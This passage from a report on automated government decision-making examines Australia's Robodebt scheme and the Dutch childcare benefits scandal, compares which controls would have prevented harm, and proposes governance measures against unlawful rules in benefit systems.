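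A ban on collecting disputed debts would have reduced the harm from the debts that remained. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency not start or continue recovery while a debt is under review or in dispute, unless the law expressly allows it. The ban protects only people who object, and many never replied to the first letter.

Overriding individual decisions would have achieved much less. An officer who corrected one debt did not change the rule that produced the next, and managers had restricted what officers could correct. The department was able to stop the system, as it showed by pausing it in early 2017, but it restarted the system without removing the cause. A proper test for returning to service would have prevented this only if managers had been willing to treat averaging as the fault.

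Rules written for AI might not have applied to such simple software. Vought's memorandum for US federal agencies excludes it, and the EU's AI Act largely does too. An agency in the EU would still have to comply with data protection law, which limits solely automated decisions whether or not the software learns from data. The benefits agency should therefore use its control table for simple rules as well as for its learned model.

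### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued parents over childcare benefits, mainly between 2005 and 2019. Early official estimates put the number of victims at about 26,000, and the authorities later recognised more than 30,000. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes or jobs, or went deeply into debt.

Parents received the benefit in advance and had to prove later that they qualified, including that they had paid part of the childcare costs themselves. For years, the authority treated this proof as all or nothing. A parent who had received €15,000 but could not prove a €200 payment might have to return the full amount. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which prevented them from getting an affordable repayment plan.

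From 2013, a model helped select applications for checks by giving each one a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Unlike Robodebt, the model learned from past cases. Until 2018, one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

A person therefore reviewed the applications that the model selected. But Amnesty International found that officials did not learn why an application had received a high score. An official who knows only that a family received a high risk score may look for fraud and treat a missing receipt as confirmation.

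The model selected only some of the families. A fraud team also investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to groups of parents who used them, without first establishing whether each parent had done anything wrong. In one case that began in 2014, this affected more than 200 families.

Parents could object and then go to court, but objections often took a long time, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. In March 2017 a legal adviser at the tax authority wrote that the authority had acted wrongly in the case of the 200 families and should compensate them, but managers did not follow this advice. The National Ombudsman also called for compensation that August. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking questions, and the government began to acknowledge the scale of the problem in 2019.

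A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021, and recognised victims became entitled to at least €30,000 each. A second parliamentary inquiry reached similarly severe conclusions in 2024.

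### Which controls would have worked?

The two cases differ in their technology and in how people entered the process, but the same controls tend to succeed or fail in both:

| Control | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Treat missing data as a reason to ask, not as proof | Would probably have prevented most of the wrong debts | Would have let many parents supply a missing document |
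| Compare errors across groups | Would have shown that people with irregular work fared worst | Would probably have revealed the effect of nationality |
| Show the reviewer the reason and the source | Would have helped officers explain and correct debts | Would have made it easier to question a high risk score |
| Continue payments, or suspend recovery, during a dispute | Would have protected people who objected | Would have protected families while officials investigated |
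| Let caseworkers override single decisions | Would have corrected some debts but left the rule in place | Would have done little while officials had to demand full repayment |
| Obtain internal legal advice | Failed, because officials kept the problem out of the Cabinet proposal | Failed, because managers did not follow the advice |
| Allow appeals and outside review | Failed, because officials misled the Ombudsman and the department disregarded tribunal rulings | Failed until 2019, because the highest court upheld the approach |

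The controls in the upper part of the table deal with mistakes about individual people. They would have reduced the harm considerably if managers had agreed to introduce them. But removing nationality from the Dutch model, for example, would have changed which families officials checked without changing what happened to a family with a missing receipt.

The lower part of the table concerns the policy itself. If the policy is unlawful or far too harsh, a caseworker who follows it correctly still causes harm. Better accuracy can increase that harm, because an agency that finds every parent with a missing receipt will demand full repayment from more people.

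### A sixth risk: the rule itself

The benefits agency should therefore add a sixth risk to its table, which is that the rule the system applies may be unlawful:

| Part of the design | For an unlawful rule |
|---|---|
| Person exposed | Everyone whose claim the rule decides |
| Requirement | Benefit law and data protection law |
| Design change | Attach the legal advice to the proposal for the system, and publish the rule |
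| Trigger | A legal doubt that remains open after three months, or an appeal ruling against the method |
| Fallback | Stop deciding claims under the rule, and have caseworkers check individual records |
| Override | A body outside the agency can suspend the rule for everyone |
| Owner | A senior lawyer who is not responsible for the expected savings |
| Evidence | Outside auditors can see the advice, the rulings and the agency's replies |

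Several of these measures follow the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Its 57 recommendations included that budget proposals to Cabinet come with legal advice on whether legislation is needed, and that departments either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. It also wanted agencies to publish their business rules and algorithms, and to tell senior officials about tribunal rulings with significant legal implications. The Commission suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. A power to suspend those decisions goes further, but the tribunal's experience in Robodebt suggests that a body that can rule only on single cases may have little effect on the next 100,000 cases.

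Services Australia, which now runs the benefit payments, says the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has implemented the ones on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

These measures still depend on people the agency does not control. Under NIST's guidance, organisations decide whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or use should proceed. It is right to require this decision, but in Australia the people who would have made it were under intense pressure to deliver savings. An outside body can also be wrong, as the Dutch court was for years. Giving several independent bodies access to the same evidence lowers this risk, although they can all be wrong if they all rely on the agency's account.

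Publication is harder for an agency to obstruct because people can use published decisions without the agency's cooperation. The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions on social security if they involve significant conclusions of law or have implications for policy. If the rulings against averaging had been easy to find in 2016, a journalist could have counted them and a debt adviser could have cited them in the next claimant's appeal.
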